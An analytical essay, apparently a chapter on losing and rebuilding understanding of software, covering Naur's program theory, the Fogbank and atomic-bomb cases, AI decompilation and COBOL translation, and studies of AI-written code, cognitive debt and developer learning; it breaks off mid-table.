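SNAFUcatchers sharply distinguished dangerous interactions between components from technical debt, which they described as known before anybody takes it on, visible in the code and removable by reorganising it. This distinction is too neat, because Cunningham's debt included everything that programmers learned only after writing the code, so they could not have known all of it in advance. But the two hazards do differ in location, since programmers can tidy every component of a system and still leave a dangerous interaction between two of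 them.

The report considers the objection that better design, review and testing would prevent such failures, but points out that the companies concerned already used these methods. This shows that the methods missed some hazards, but it doesn't show how many they caught. The idea is also hard to test, because nobody can count hazards that are defined as invisible until they cause trouble. The hazards may also be easier to find than this definition implies. If the engineers had deliberately stopped the log collector on a quiet afternoon, they would probably have discovered the problem with the typed commands.

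### Two invented systems

Imagine a controller that decides when to disconnect a power line. Its 20,000 lines of code have passed thorough tests and worked for 25 years, but everyone who wrote them has retired. The operators know what the controller does and when to override it, and its record gives them good reason to trust it in familiar conditions. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this kind of trust for simulations, arguing that people can rely on results from an opaque process if they have good evidence that it is reliable. But nobody is ready to modify the controller. If new solar farms start sending power along the line in the opposite direction, the old tests may not apply and somebody may have to change the code.

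No existing group understands this controller well enough to change it. But an engineer who worked through 100 lines a day would finish in 200 working days, so a group could probably learn it at a reasonable cost, and there is no reason to think it is beyond human understanding. It is harder to say whether reading the code would also reveal why its programmers wrote it that way. Control also depends on timing. If the solar farms open in three months and one engineer starts reading today, the operator has lost control of the controller for that purpose, at least temporarily.

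Suppose a water company has 40 computer systems, each with complete, accurate documents and a team that knows it well, but nobody has mapped how the systems affect one another. The program that runs the pumps records each action in a log before it takes the next, and the billing system stores its files on the same disk. When the billing files fill the disk, the pump program cannot write to its log, and the pumps stop.

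No existing group understood the combination. Forty systems form 780 pairs, which engineers could test in less than a year at four pairs a day. They also form 9,880 groups of three, which would take more than ten years at the same rate, and teams would keep changing the systems in the meantime. Mapping every combination is probably impossible at any reasonable cost. But people are capable of understanding a particular combination, since a person can explain the full disk in one sentence once it has happened.

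The power company can predict its problem because it knows when people retire, and it can train successors or buy a new controller. The water company may not know it has a problem, and its good documents could make it overconfident. It would not gain much from more training in each system, and would do better to reduce the connections between them, or to stop one on purpose and watch what happens to the others.

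Even so, the water company is in less danger of losing control. When the pumps stop, it can bring both teams into one room to combine what they know, as the companies at the workshop in effect did. If the people who wrote the pump program had also retired, the company would have to trace an unfamiliar interaction through a program that nobody there could read with confidence, while its customers had no water.

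## Can lost understanding be rebuilt?

After 200 days of reading the power company's controller, an engineer should know what each line does. Premise 4 depends on whether she can also find out why each line is there and then change it without damaging the rest of the program. Naur (1985) doubted that this was possible. *Programming as Theory Building* argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that they could never write all of it down.

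### What programmers know

Wyssusek (2007), in *A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "Programming as Theory Building"*, traces the opposing view to a 1968 NATO conference. Participants introduced the term "software engineering" there, hoping to give programming the kind of foundations that older branches of engineering had. Many people came to think of programming as following the right method. If they were right, one trained programmer could replace another, and premise 4 would be hard to defend.

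Naur took his idea of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration has Newton's theory only if she also sees how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognises similar cases when she meets them. Naur thought that nobody could reduce this recognition to rules, any more than they could write down criteria for recognising a face or a tune.

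A program theory is the same kind of knowledge applied to a program. The controller's programmers could have explained what each part of it stands for in the world, for example that a certain counter measures how long a cable has been overheating. They could also have explained what the program leaves out and why a limit is 30 seconds and not 40. When somebody asked for a change, they could have seen which of the program's existing capabilities it resembled, and therefore where to make it. Naur held that documents cannot fully supply any of this knowledge.

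Knowing how to fit a change into a program's design matters most for control. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right output. Some extend the design, while others are patches that ignore it, and Naur argued that only a person with the program theory can tell them apart. This would explain why Parnas's "ignorant surgery" does so much damage even when each change works.

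Naur's main evidence was the history of a compiler. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and a promise of advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases they ignored facilities described at length in the documents and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives, so the new compiler turned out well. Other programmers later took it over without the first group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it entirely ineffective.

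His other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was being designed. They diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had its documentation and full guidance, but regularly got into difficulties that the fault-finders cleared up easily.

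Naur knew these cases from his own work or from people directly involved, and he gave no names or measurements. The second group to work on the compiler might have noticed their mistakes after another year with the code. Deadlines could also have contributed to the compiler's later decline, since even teams that understand their systems well can fall into the capability trap. Still, the second group were well-motivated programmers with good documents, and they would have damaged the design if nobody had stopped them.

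### The death and revival of a program

Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, the power company's controller is dead, although it works every day. The heating program in Grand Rapids stayed alive while its author could still be reached by phone.

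To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already have its theory. Naur compared this to learning a musical instrument, which students do mostly by playing under supervision. If the old team has gone, a new one can try to rebuild the theory, which he called revival.

Naur claimed that reviving a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He also made the much weaker claim that revival is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the original one and does not quite fit the code. The claims are consistent because the second applies when the new programmers know something of the original team's theory. Naur thought that an owner would hardly ever give a dead program to people who knew nothing of that theory.

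The impossibility claim rests on the idea that nobody can write a theory down in full. But a reader may still be able to form a theory from an incomplete account. No textbook contains rules for recognising every case of Newtonian motion, yet some people have learned mechanics from a textbook, its exercises and a few experiments. Naur could answer that most of them had a teacher.

A new team can also learn more from a program that still runs than from its documentation. They can give it unusual inputs, change one line in a test copy to see what breaks, and watch how people use the results. This is much of the practice that Naur considered essential, though without the supervision. His claim that rebuilding is impossible therefore applies only to the narrow case where people can read about a program but can't experiment with it or ask anyone about it.

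Whether lost understanding can be rebuilt also depends on what counts as success. Nobody could confirm that a new team had recovered exactly the theory the first team had, because there is no way to compare the understanding of people who have left with that of people who have just arrived. But to control the software, the new team only needs a theory good enough to make the next change without spoiling the design, even if the first team would have disagreed with parts of it.

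Naur thought the owner of a dead program should usually discard the code rather than revive it, and let the new team solve the problem afresh, because this was more likely to produce a viable program at the same cost or less. He wrote that fitting a theory to somebody else's code is frustrating, and that newcomers feel torn between the code and their own ideas. His advice weakens the case that the loss is permanent, since it assumes the owner can replace a dead program.

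He gave no figures for the claim about cost, and the failed replacement projects described earlier suggest that he was too optimistic about large systems. A team can solve a problem afresh only if somebody can still say what the problem is. For a state pension, the team can read the law. But if the clerks have learned the exceptions only from what appears on their screens, and nobody has kept the rulings behind them, the old program is the only complete statement of the problem. The owner would be unwise to discard it before somebody has studied it.

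### Copying the atomic bomb

Other fields have lost knowledge of this kind, or tried to acquire it without the people who had it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could forget how to build nuclear weapons in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, is very hard to lose once it has spread. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, passes from person to person through practice and can die out with the people who have it.

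The history of the first atomic bomb suggests that tacit knowledge mattered a great deal. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the design's theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

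The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than developing the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said that the information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments his team had to do. Britain had an advantage because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could write a manual from memory. Its copy took five years and, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, ended up with a significantly different design.

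These durations exaggerate the difficulty of recovering know-how. Both countries had to create an industry to produce the nuclear material, the Soviet Union just after a devastating war. British departments with other priorities were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that every country after the United States seems to have succeeded in its first test, which counts against the view that such skills can hardly be transferred.

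Livermore, an American laboratory founded in 1952, did worse. It had access to the documents of Los Alamos but few people who had designed a weapon. It tried a new design instead of copying one, and its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. Other countries used documents and hard work to reproduce a known result, while Livermore needed two more years to make a different design work. Its new design may simply have been a bad idea, so this one case is not conclusive. But it resembles the case of Naur's compiler, where the second group's trouble began when it tried to extend the compiler.

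MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that weapons designers' tacit knowledge might vanish after a gap of perhaps two generations, but they wrote that such a loss "need not be permanent". Modern archaeologists believe they have relearned the Stone Age craft of shaping flint, although nobody can be sure that they do it as their ancestors did. Unlike the first bomb designers, later generations would know that a bomb is possible. They could also draw on related skills in the nuclear power industry and might settle for a cruder device.

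An operator that has lost its understanding of a payment system has all of these advantages. It knows that such systems can work, it can hire programmers who have maintained similar ones, and it could offer a simpler service for a while. Unlike the Soviet designers, it also has the old system, which is still running.

### Remaking Fogbank

The best-documented recovery concerns Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of one type, the W76, and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reported that the agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records from the 1980s, almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant had survived.

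The agency knew all this and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and consider developing a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, and money for the pilot plant went to other programmes. The agency also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late.

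The Los Alamos laboratory's article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" later explained what had gone wrong. According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new process made a purer material, without an impurity that the warheads needed. The staff revised the process to restore the impurity, and production could go ahead in 2008.

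This is the sort of failure Naur would have predicted. The people who rebuilt the process followed the records, which had not led them to treat the impurity as necessary, so their product looked better than the original. They found the mistake because they could test the product, and as far as the published accounts show, they corrected it without the original experts' guidance. The effort took about eight years.

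GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping an idle assembly plant ready. That is small for a programme whose estimated cost was never below $2.1 billion, and it may still overstate the cost of the lost knowledge. GAO noted that the late opening of the new plant accounted almost exactly for the year's delay, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the report showed bad management rather than a lack of expertise.

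The NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had met the normal difficulties of restarting complex production, made worse by retirements, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The agency had a reputation to protect. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* pointed out that other people used the loss to argue for entirely new warheads, which gave them a reason to exaggerate it. Both sides agreed that experienced people had left and that their absence made the work harder.

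Better records would probably have helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes the opposite case, the Rocky Flats plant, where teams made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. The plant has closed, but the laboratory still uses the plant's records to make decisions. Even when documents cannot convey a whole theory, they can make it much easier to rebuild.

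### How AI reconstructs finished programs

A company that sells a video game normally keeps the source code, the text its programmers wrote, and gives customers only the machine instructions compiled from it. Decompilation means working backwards from those instructions to readable source code. Amateurs have decompiled old games to improve them or run them on new machines. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported that this work had been slow and "brutally difficult", but that AI now did it easily. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, also found that AI models had made it much easier to take games apart and adapt them, and that some decompilation groups had given up.

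Many of these projects aim at what enthusiasts call matching decompilation. The programmer writes a piece of source code, compiles it with the compiler the game's makers used, and compares the result with the original instructions. If every byte is the same, the new code does exactly what the old code did. Any differences show the programmer where to look next.

This check suits AI because a computer can run it in moments without human judgement. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of correctly reconstructing a function (a small unit of a program), and each attempt is independent. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent, and the check identifies any correct ones. Without it, a person would have 50 candidates, about five of them right, and no quick way to tell which.

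The check also stops errors from accumulating. Without it, a model that got 99 per cent of functions right would leave about 20 faults in a game with 2,000 functions, and somebody would have to find them. If every function matches, the reconstructed game behaves like the original, even in situations that no tester has tried. Nobody has to run the 2¹⁰⁰ routes, because the instructions are known to be identical.

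Code can match the original game perfectly and still be hard to understand, with meaningless names and baffling structure. In October 2026 the creator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked progress on decompilation projects, announced that he would close its public index. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, he said that misuse of the projects, notably with AI, had broken the community side of the work. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* blamed a wave of low-effort AI work. That complaint is compatible with AI being good at producing matches, because matching code can still be unreadable.

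The closure also matters for premise 4. Volunteers who spent months on a game learned how it worked, and the site's progress bars were meant to motivate them. If a model produces the source code overnight, the code survives, but fewer people build the theory that comes from writing it.

### Translating old business software

Owners of old infrastructure are often in a better position than these hobbyists, because they still have the source code. But it is in a language few people know, such as COBOL, and they want to translate it into another. They cannot use the byte-for-byte check, because a new language and compiler produce different instructions even when the translation is perfect. Instead, they have to run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

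Such a comparison readily finds common errors. COBOL, for example, drops any digits that do not fit in a result unless the programmer tells it to round. If a weekly benefit is 47 per cent of a wage of $513.10, the exact benefit is $241.157. The old program may pay $241.15, while a translation that rounds to the nearest cent pays $241.16. About half of all claims would differ in this way, so testing even a hundred old claims would almost certainly reveal the error.

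Rare conditions are much harder to test. A translated program that matched the old one's results on every unemployment claim from 2019 might still mishandle a type of claim that first appeared in 2020. For a controller on a power line, engineers can give the new program the same measurements as the old one and record what it would have done, without letting it act. This is safe, but the fault they most want to test may not occur for ten years.

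Reports on a translation project should therefore state how many real cases the old and new programs handled identically, which unusual cases the owner tried, and how many errors appeared after the switch. The British government has said that AI tools did nine months of work on old code in four weeks, but that figure measures only speed. It is still encouraging, because time was one of the main obstacles to revival. If a model can explain the controller's code in a few days, the engineer can start asking useful questions much sooner.

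### What a perfect copy leaves out

Suppose AI has reconstructed a pension program exactly, including a line that adds three days to every payment date. The line could reflect a grace period in the law, allow for slow post, compensate for an error in another program that is no longer used, or simply be a mistake. The copy would match the original in all four cases, so comparing the two provides no evidence about which is true.

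A model's suggested reason may well be right, but a wrong one can sound just as convincing. Engineers can sometimes test the reason indirectly. If the three days were meant to allow for postal delivery, the program might not add them to electronic payments. If they came from the law, a statute or an old circular should mention them, and the line should have been added to the code at about the same time. Sometimes, though, the evidence will be gone.

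In many such cases, the owner does not need to know the original reason. A pension office that cannot discover why its program adds three days can follow what the law requires now. This takes somebody with the authority to decide as well as somebody who can read code. If the program has underpaid widows slightly for twenty years, a faithful copy will keep underpaying them. Correcting the error will raise the question of arrears, and testing against the old program cannot settle what the office owes.

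Correcting an apparent mistake can also do harm. Other programs may rely on the old behaviour, as in Regehr's example of the repaired library. Similarly, the engineers who made Fogbank too pure had in effect removed a fault that the warhead needed. A cautious team would first reproduce the old behaviour, mistakes included, and then correct the mistakes one at a time while watching for effects elsewhere.

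The same caution applies to deliberate changes, even though the new behaviour has no original to compare against. If parliament raises pensions for people over 80, the old program cannot show what they should now get, but it can still show what everyone else should get. The team can run both versions on all the records and investigate any difference in payments to anyone else. This catches many careless patches that break something far from the code the programmer was changing.

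It does not catch a change that gives the right payments but damages the design, which was the danger in Naur's compiler. The team also has to know which cases the change should not affect. A rise for people over 80 might properly affect a younger husband or wife whose benefit depends on theirs, and an engineer who did not know this would "correct" a payment that was right. AI may become good at such judgements, although whether people would then be in control is a separate question. For now, the engineer could learn about the younger spouses from the pension rules, or from an experienced clerk if the office still has one.

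## Code written by machines

Naur held that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, but a program written by AI may never have had such a team. According to premise 5, machine-written code widens the gap between what systems do and what people understand of them. AI could do this by writing code that is harder to change than people's code, or by writing good code faster than people can learn how it works. The second problem would remain even if AI wrote better code than people do.

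### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI created more than a quarter of the company's new code, and Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30 per cent of its code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites both statements, along with a 2025 survey in which 84 per cent of professional developers used AI coding tools or planned to. These shares are almost certainly higher by now. Liu and colleagues searched public projects for changes labelled as made by AI and found that the monthly number rose sharply from the middle of 2025, although some of the rise may come from tools labelling their work more often.

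The share of a company's code that AI wrote is a poor guide to how well its staff understand the code. A programmer who accepts a suggested ending for a line she was already typing still knows what the line does. She may know almost nothing about a program written by an agent, an AI system that plans, writes and tests code by itself. Anthropic's model Claude added nearly 500,000 lines to one public project, a compiler, within a few weeks. An engineer working through 100 lines a day, the pace assumed earlier for the power company's controller, would need about 21 years to read them.

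### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, defines cognitive debt as the gap that builds up between a system's changing structure and a team's shared understanding of how and why it works and how to change it. The idea builds on Naur's program theory. Because the debt lies in people and not in the code, one team can have a lot of it and another hardly any, even when both work on the same program.

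Storey saw this in a course where student teams built software products over a semester. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is a single anecdote, and Storey does not mention how much of the code came from AI, but it suggests that cognitive debt can bring a team to a halt whoever wrote the code.

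Clean code can carry cognitive debt too. Suppose an agent writes a 10,000-line billing program for a water company, with short functions, sensible names and helpful comments, and nobody at the company reads it. The program has almost no technical debt. Then the regulator orders a rebate for homes that share a meter, and nobody knows where the program handles shared meters or what else depends on that part. The company is in a similar position to the power company whose programmers have retired, although clean code is faster to learn. If an engineer can work through 300 lines a day instead of 100, she will finish in about seven weeks instead of twenty.

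Storey later added a third kind, intent debt, in a May 2026 article in the magazine ACM Queue. A project has intent debt when nobody has properly recorded the goals, limits and reasons that should guide changes to it. The pension program that adds three unexplained days to every payment date is an example. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, summarised the model by placing technical debt in code, cognitive debt in people and intent debt in documents and other records.

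Cognitive debt and intent debt do not always occur together. Storey points out that everyone at a small start-up may understand a project even though nobody has written anything down, while a team with good documents can still fail to understand its project, as the second group in Naur's compiler story did.

In *The Intent Debt*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that this is the one kind of debt agents cannot repay. That seems right for old systems whose reasons nobody recorded, since a model can only guess at them. It is less clear for new systems. People usually instruct agents in writing, and a company that keeps those instructions may have a better record than one whose programmers made decisions in conversation. But an instruction to add three days helps the next engineer only if it includes the reason.

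Simon Willison (2026), an experienced developer, described accumulating cognitive debt in some of his own projects. He had agents add whole features without reviewing the code. It worked surprisingly well, but he lost track of what the programs could do and eventually could not decide with confidence what to do next. Willison also thinks cognitive debt doesn't matter for a lot of code. If a feature fetches some data and displays it, a developer can try it out and make a very good guess at how it works.

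One of Storey's suggested remedies is to require that at least one person fully understands each AI-generated change before release. This would stop new debt from building up, but would lose much of the speed that AI offers. If each of five engineers can fully understand 300 lines a day, the team can release at most 1,500 lines a day, however many its agents write. Some of Storey's readers replied that careful review and documentation are just good engineering. She agreed in principle, but argued that the incentives have changed because AI makes new code quick to produce, while understanding it still takes time. Skipping that work is tempting for the same reason as skipping maintenance in the capability trap.

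### The flaws AI leaves in public projects

Liu and colleagues tried to directly measure the technical debt that AI creates. They collected 302,579 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 6,299 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, each labelled as the work of one of five AI assistants. They ran automatic checkers on the code just before and after each commit, and attributed a new problem to AI if it was on a line the commit had changed.

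The checkers found 484,366 such issues, though only 9.1 per cent of the commits introduced any. About 89 per cent of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The most common, with more than 41,000 cases, was code that responds to every kind of error in the same way, which can hide a failure from the people who need to know about it. Most of the issues from each of the five assistants were code smells, so changing supplier would not remove the problem.

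Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 per cent remained in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3 per cent) and those more than nine months old (22.8 per cent), whereas steady work through the backlog should have left fewer of the older ones. Developers may therefore fix most flaws either soon or not at all, although the older issues also came from earlier tools and partly from different projects. The method could overstate or understate survival. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the survival result was right about 85 per cent of the time, and an issue counted as gone if somebody had deleted the file.

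The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether 22.7 per cent is high. Liu and colleagues left one out deliberately, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace and a supposedly human sample would contain some of its work. They cite earlier research in which flaws in human-written code lasted a long time. AI's flaws would be more persistent than people's if 15 per cent of people's flaws survived equally long, but less persistent if 40 per cent did. One possible baseline is commits made to the same projects before AI assistants existed, followed for the same number of months.

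A study by He and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. It compared changes in 807 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with changes in projects that did not. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found a sharp early rise in development speed and, in the longer run, 30 per cent more warnings from automatic checkers and 41 per cent more complexity. Liu and colleagues describe the faster development as temporary and the added complexity as persistent. This is better evidence that AI adds debt than a count of flaws in AI-written code, but it concerns one tool at an early stage.

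### When people change AI-written code

Sawada and colleagues followed 508 files that AI agents had created and 508 that people had created in the same 100 projects. The files date from before August 2025, and the researchers recorded every change to them until the end of January 2026. In their first month, the AI files received about half as many commits as the human files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and over the whole period the AI files received 1,543 commits, compared with 1,695 for the human files. Changes to AI files also tended to affect a smaller part of the file.

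The AI files may have received little maintenance because they were sound. Sawada and colleagues raise that possibility and two less reassuring ones, that developers avoided the files because they were hard to understand and that the files were not used much. Their figures are some evidence against avoidance, because developers added features to the AI files more often than to the human ones (336 commits compared with 256). They fixed bugs in the AI files less often (181 commits compared with 284).

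People made 83 per cent of the later changes to the AI files and 93 per cent of the changes to the human files. The human share may have been lower, because Sawada and colleagues identified agents by the name on each commit. If a developer submitted an agent's change under her own name, it counted as human work. The figures therefore suggest, but don't establish, that people were still learning how the AI code worked because they had to change it.

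Neither study of public projects shows how hard the code was to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers gave each solution to a new developer, chosen at random, who extended it without AI. The new developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. Any advantage from AI was small and very uncertain, and the researchers found no consistent sign of harm.

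This experiment fits the definition of code decay well, because it measured how long the next change took. It is good evidence that AI-assisted code is not necessarily harder for a newcomer to change. However, Borg and colleagues ran it in late 2024, before agents were common, and it covered one round of changes to one application. It was also not designed to detect cognitive debt, since everybody in the second phase was new to the code and had no understanding of it to lose. In a company, the person who makes the next change often made the last one too, and her advantage over a newcomer may shrink if AI did most of the work.

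### What happens when agents extend their own code

Code decay builds up over many changes, so a test with one round of changes could easily miss it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs repeatedly, across 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python programs. In later stages, the tool has to support more languages, search by code structure and correct what it finds. At each stage the agent sees only the new requirements and its existing code, not its earlier reasoning or the tests used to grade the result.

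Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They start with cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent routes through a function and is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Then:

- mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)
- erosion = total mass of functions with a CC above 10 ÷ total mass of all functions

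Suppose a program has one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5. An agent has to add five decisions in 44 lines. If it puts them in the large function, that function's mass rises to 25 × √144, or 300, and erosion rises to 0.6. If it writes a separate function for them, erosion falls to about 0.45. The measure shows whether an agent keeps adding patches to the same place.

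Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the comparison projects. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of the 196 comparison projects with usable histories. The difference was smaller for verbosity, the share of duplicated or needlessly long code, which rose in 75.5 per cent of the agents' runs and 68 per cent of the comparison projects.

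The agents' code also eroded about five times as fast per step as the human code, but the steps were not equivalent. An agent's step was a whole new stage of a small program, while a human step was the interval between two commits sampled from a project's history. One new feature can transform a program of a few hundred lines but barely affect the average of a program with a million. The human sample also included only projects that people had kept maintaining, which excludes many of the worst.

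It is less clear that erosion makes the next change harder. Erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next stage (−0.018) and a weak one with the cost of that stage (0.167). Program length was a better predictor of both (−0.212 and 0.502). The average cost of a stage more than doubled over a run, but the programs were growing, and later requirements may have been harder. Agents clearly built programs with a worse structure by this measure, but that structure did little harm over runs of three to eight stages. It would have far more time to matter in a program used for thirty years.

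Simple instructions made a large difference. The researchers tried a prompt that told agents to keep their code clean and avoid oversized functions:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, clean-code prompt | Stages passing every test, plain prompt | Stages passing every test, clean-code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
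| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the clean-code prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 both averaged less erosion than the human projects. But GPT 5.5 passed every test at fewer stages with the prompt than without it, and in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage. Only GPT 5.4 improved its code over a run.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found that excessive length and gradual degradation were recurring problems. It suggested that training may be partly to blame, since some common methods reward longer answers, although the research behind this did not examine code quality directly. If so, the models' developers may be able to correct it. All the models in the table are out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best agents perform now.

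### What programmers learn when AI does the work

Even faultless code creates cognitive debt if the people responsible for it learn less from producing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when they use AI, in a randomised trial connected with Anthropic. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library for running several jobs at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

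InfoQ (2026) reports that the developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and correcting errors. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably gave them useful practice.

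Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
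| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. This suggests that AI need not reduce learning if people use it to understand the work. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested to begin with. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, since agents require less thought about what to ask.

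An experiment with students, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), found a similar loss that lasted at least two days. Students who used ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on a coding task, and those who worked without AI scored 69 per cent. Straight after the session, only 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 22 of the 26 other students. On a quiz 48 hours later, the ChatGPT users averaged 39 per cent and the others 52 per cent.

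These experiments measured what people learned in about an hour. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those connected with teams at two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards AI use was associated with better performance without AI. The study is observational, so it can't establish that AI caused either pattern, but the results fit the idea that some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it instead of practising.

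If the second group grows, premise 4 becomes more plausible, because fewer people will be able to take over from those who retire. The evidence on premise 5 is indirect, because none of these studies compared two teams that had maintained the same large system for years, one with AI and one without. A developer may forget the details of Trio and still know her company's software well. But it would be surprising if people who could not remember a line of a program they had just submitted understood why a much larger one was written the way it was.

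### Can agents repay the debt?

AI adds debt, but it can also repair code. In the public projects, AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of about 7,000. They did worse on security issues, which are more serious, introducing about one and a half times as many as they fixed. If later models do the same work more accurately, they could remove much of the debt left by people and earlier models.

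In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on the complexity of their code while they worked on SlopCodeBench and two other benchmarks. On SlopCodeBench, all four models kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every stage, far below the human average of 0.34. They re-edited between 87 and 94 per cent of the functions that the reports flagged. On a third benchmark, SWE-EVO, the estimates also fell for every model, but the reduction was statistically clear for only two of the four. The stage-by-stage decline that the clean-code prompt rarely stopped therefore seems avoidable, at least in small programs.

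An agent can lower its erosion score without making the program much easier to understand. Suppose a function contains 25 decisions, and the agent splits it into three functions with eight, eight and nine. None has a CC above 10, so the erosion of that code falls from 1 to 0. But all 25 decisions are still there, and a reader may have to follow all three functions at once. To find out whether such changes help, researchers would have to repeat Borg and colleagues' experiment and time other developers as they extend the resulting code.

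Whether better agents reduce a system's debt also depends on what its owner does with the time they save. In the earlier illustration of the tipping point, the team began with the figures in the first row below. The other rows show what could happen if AI halved the effort that each change takes:

| Required changes a year | Effort per change | Debt retired per unit of repair effort | Next year's debt | Tipping point |
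|---|---|---|---|---|
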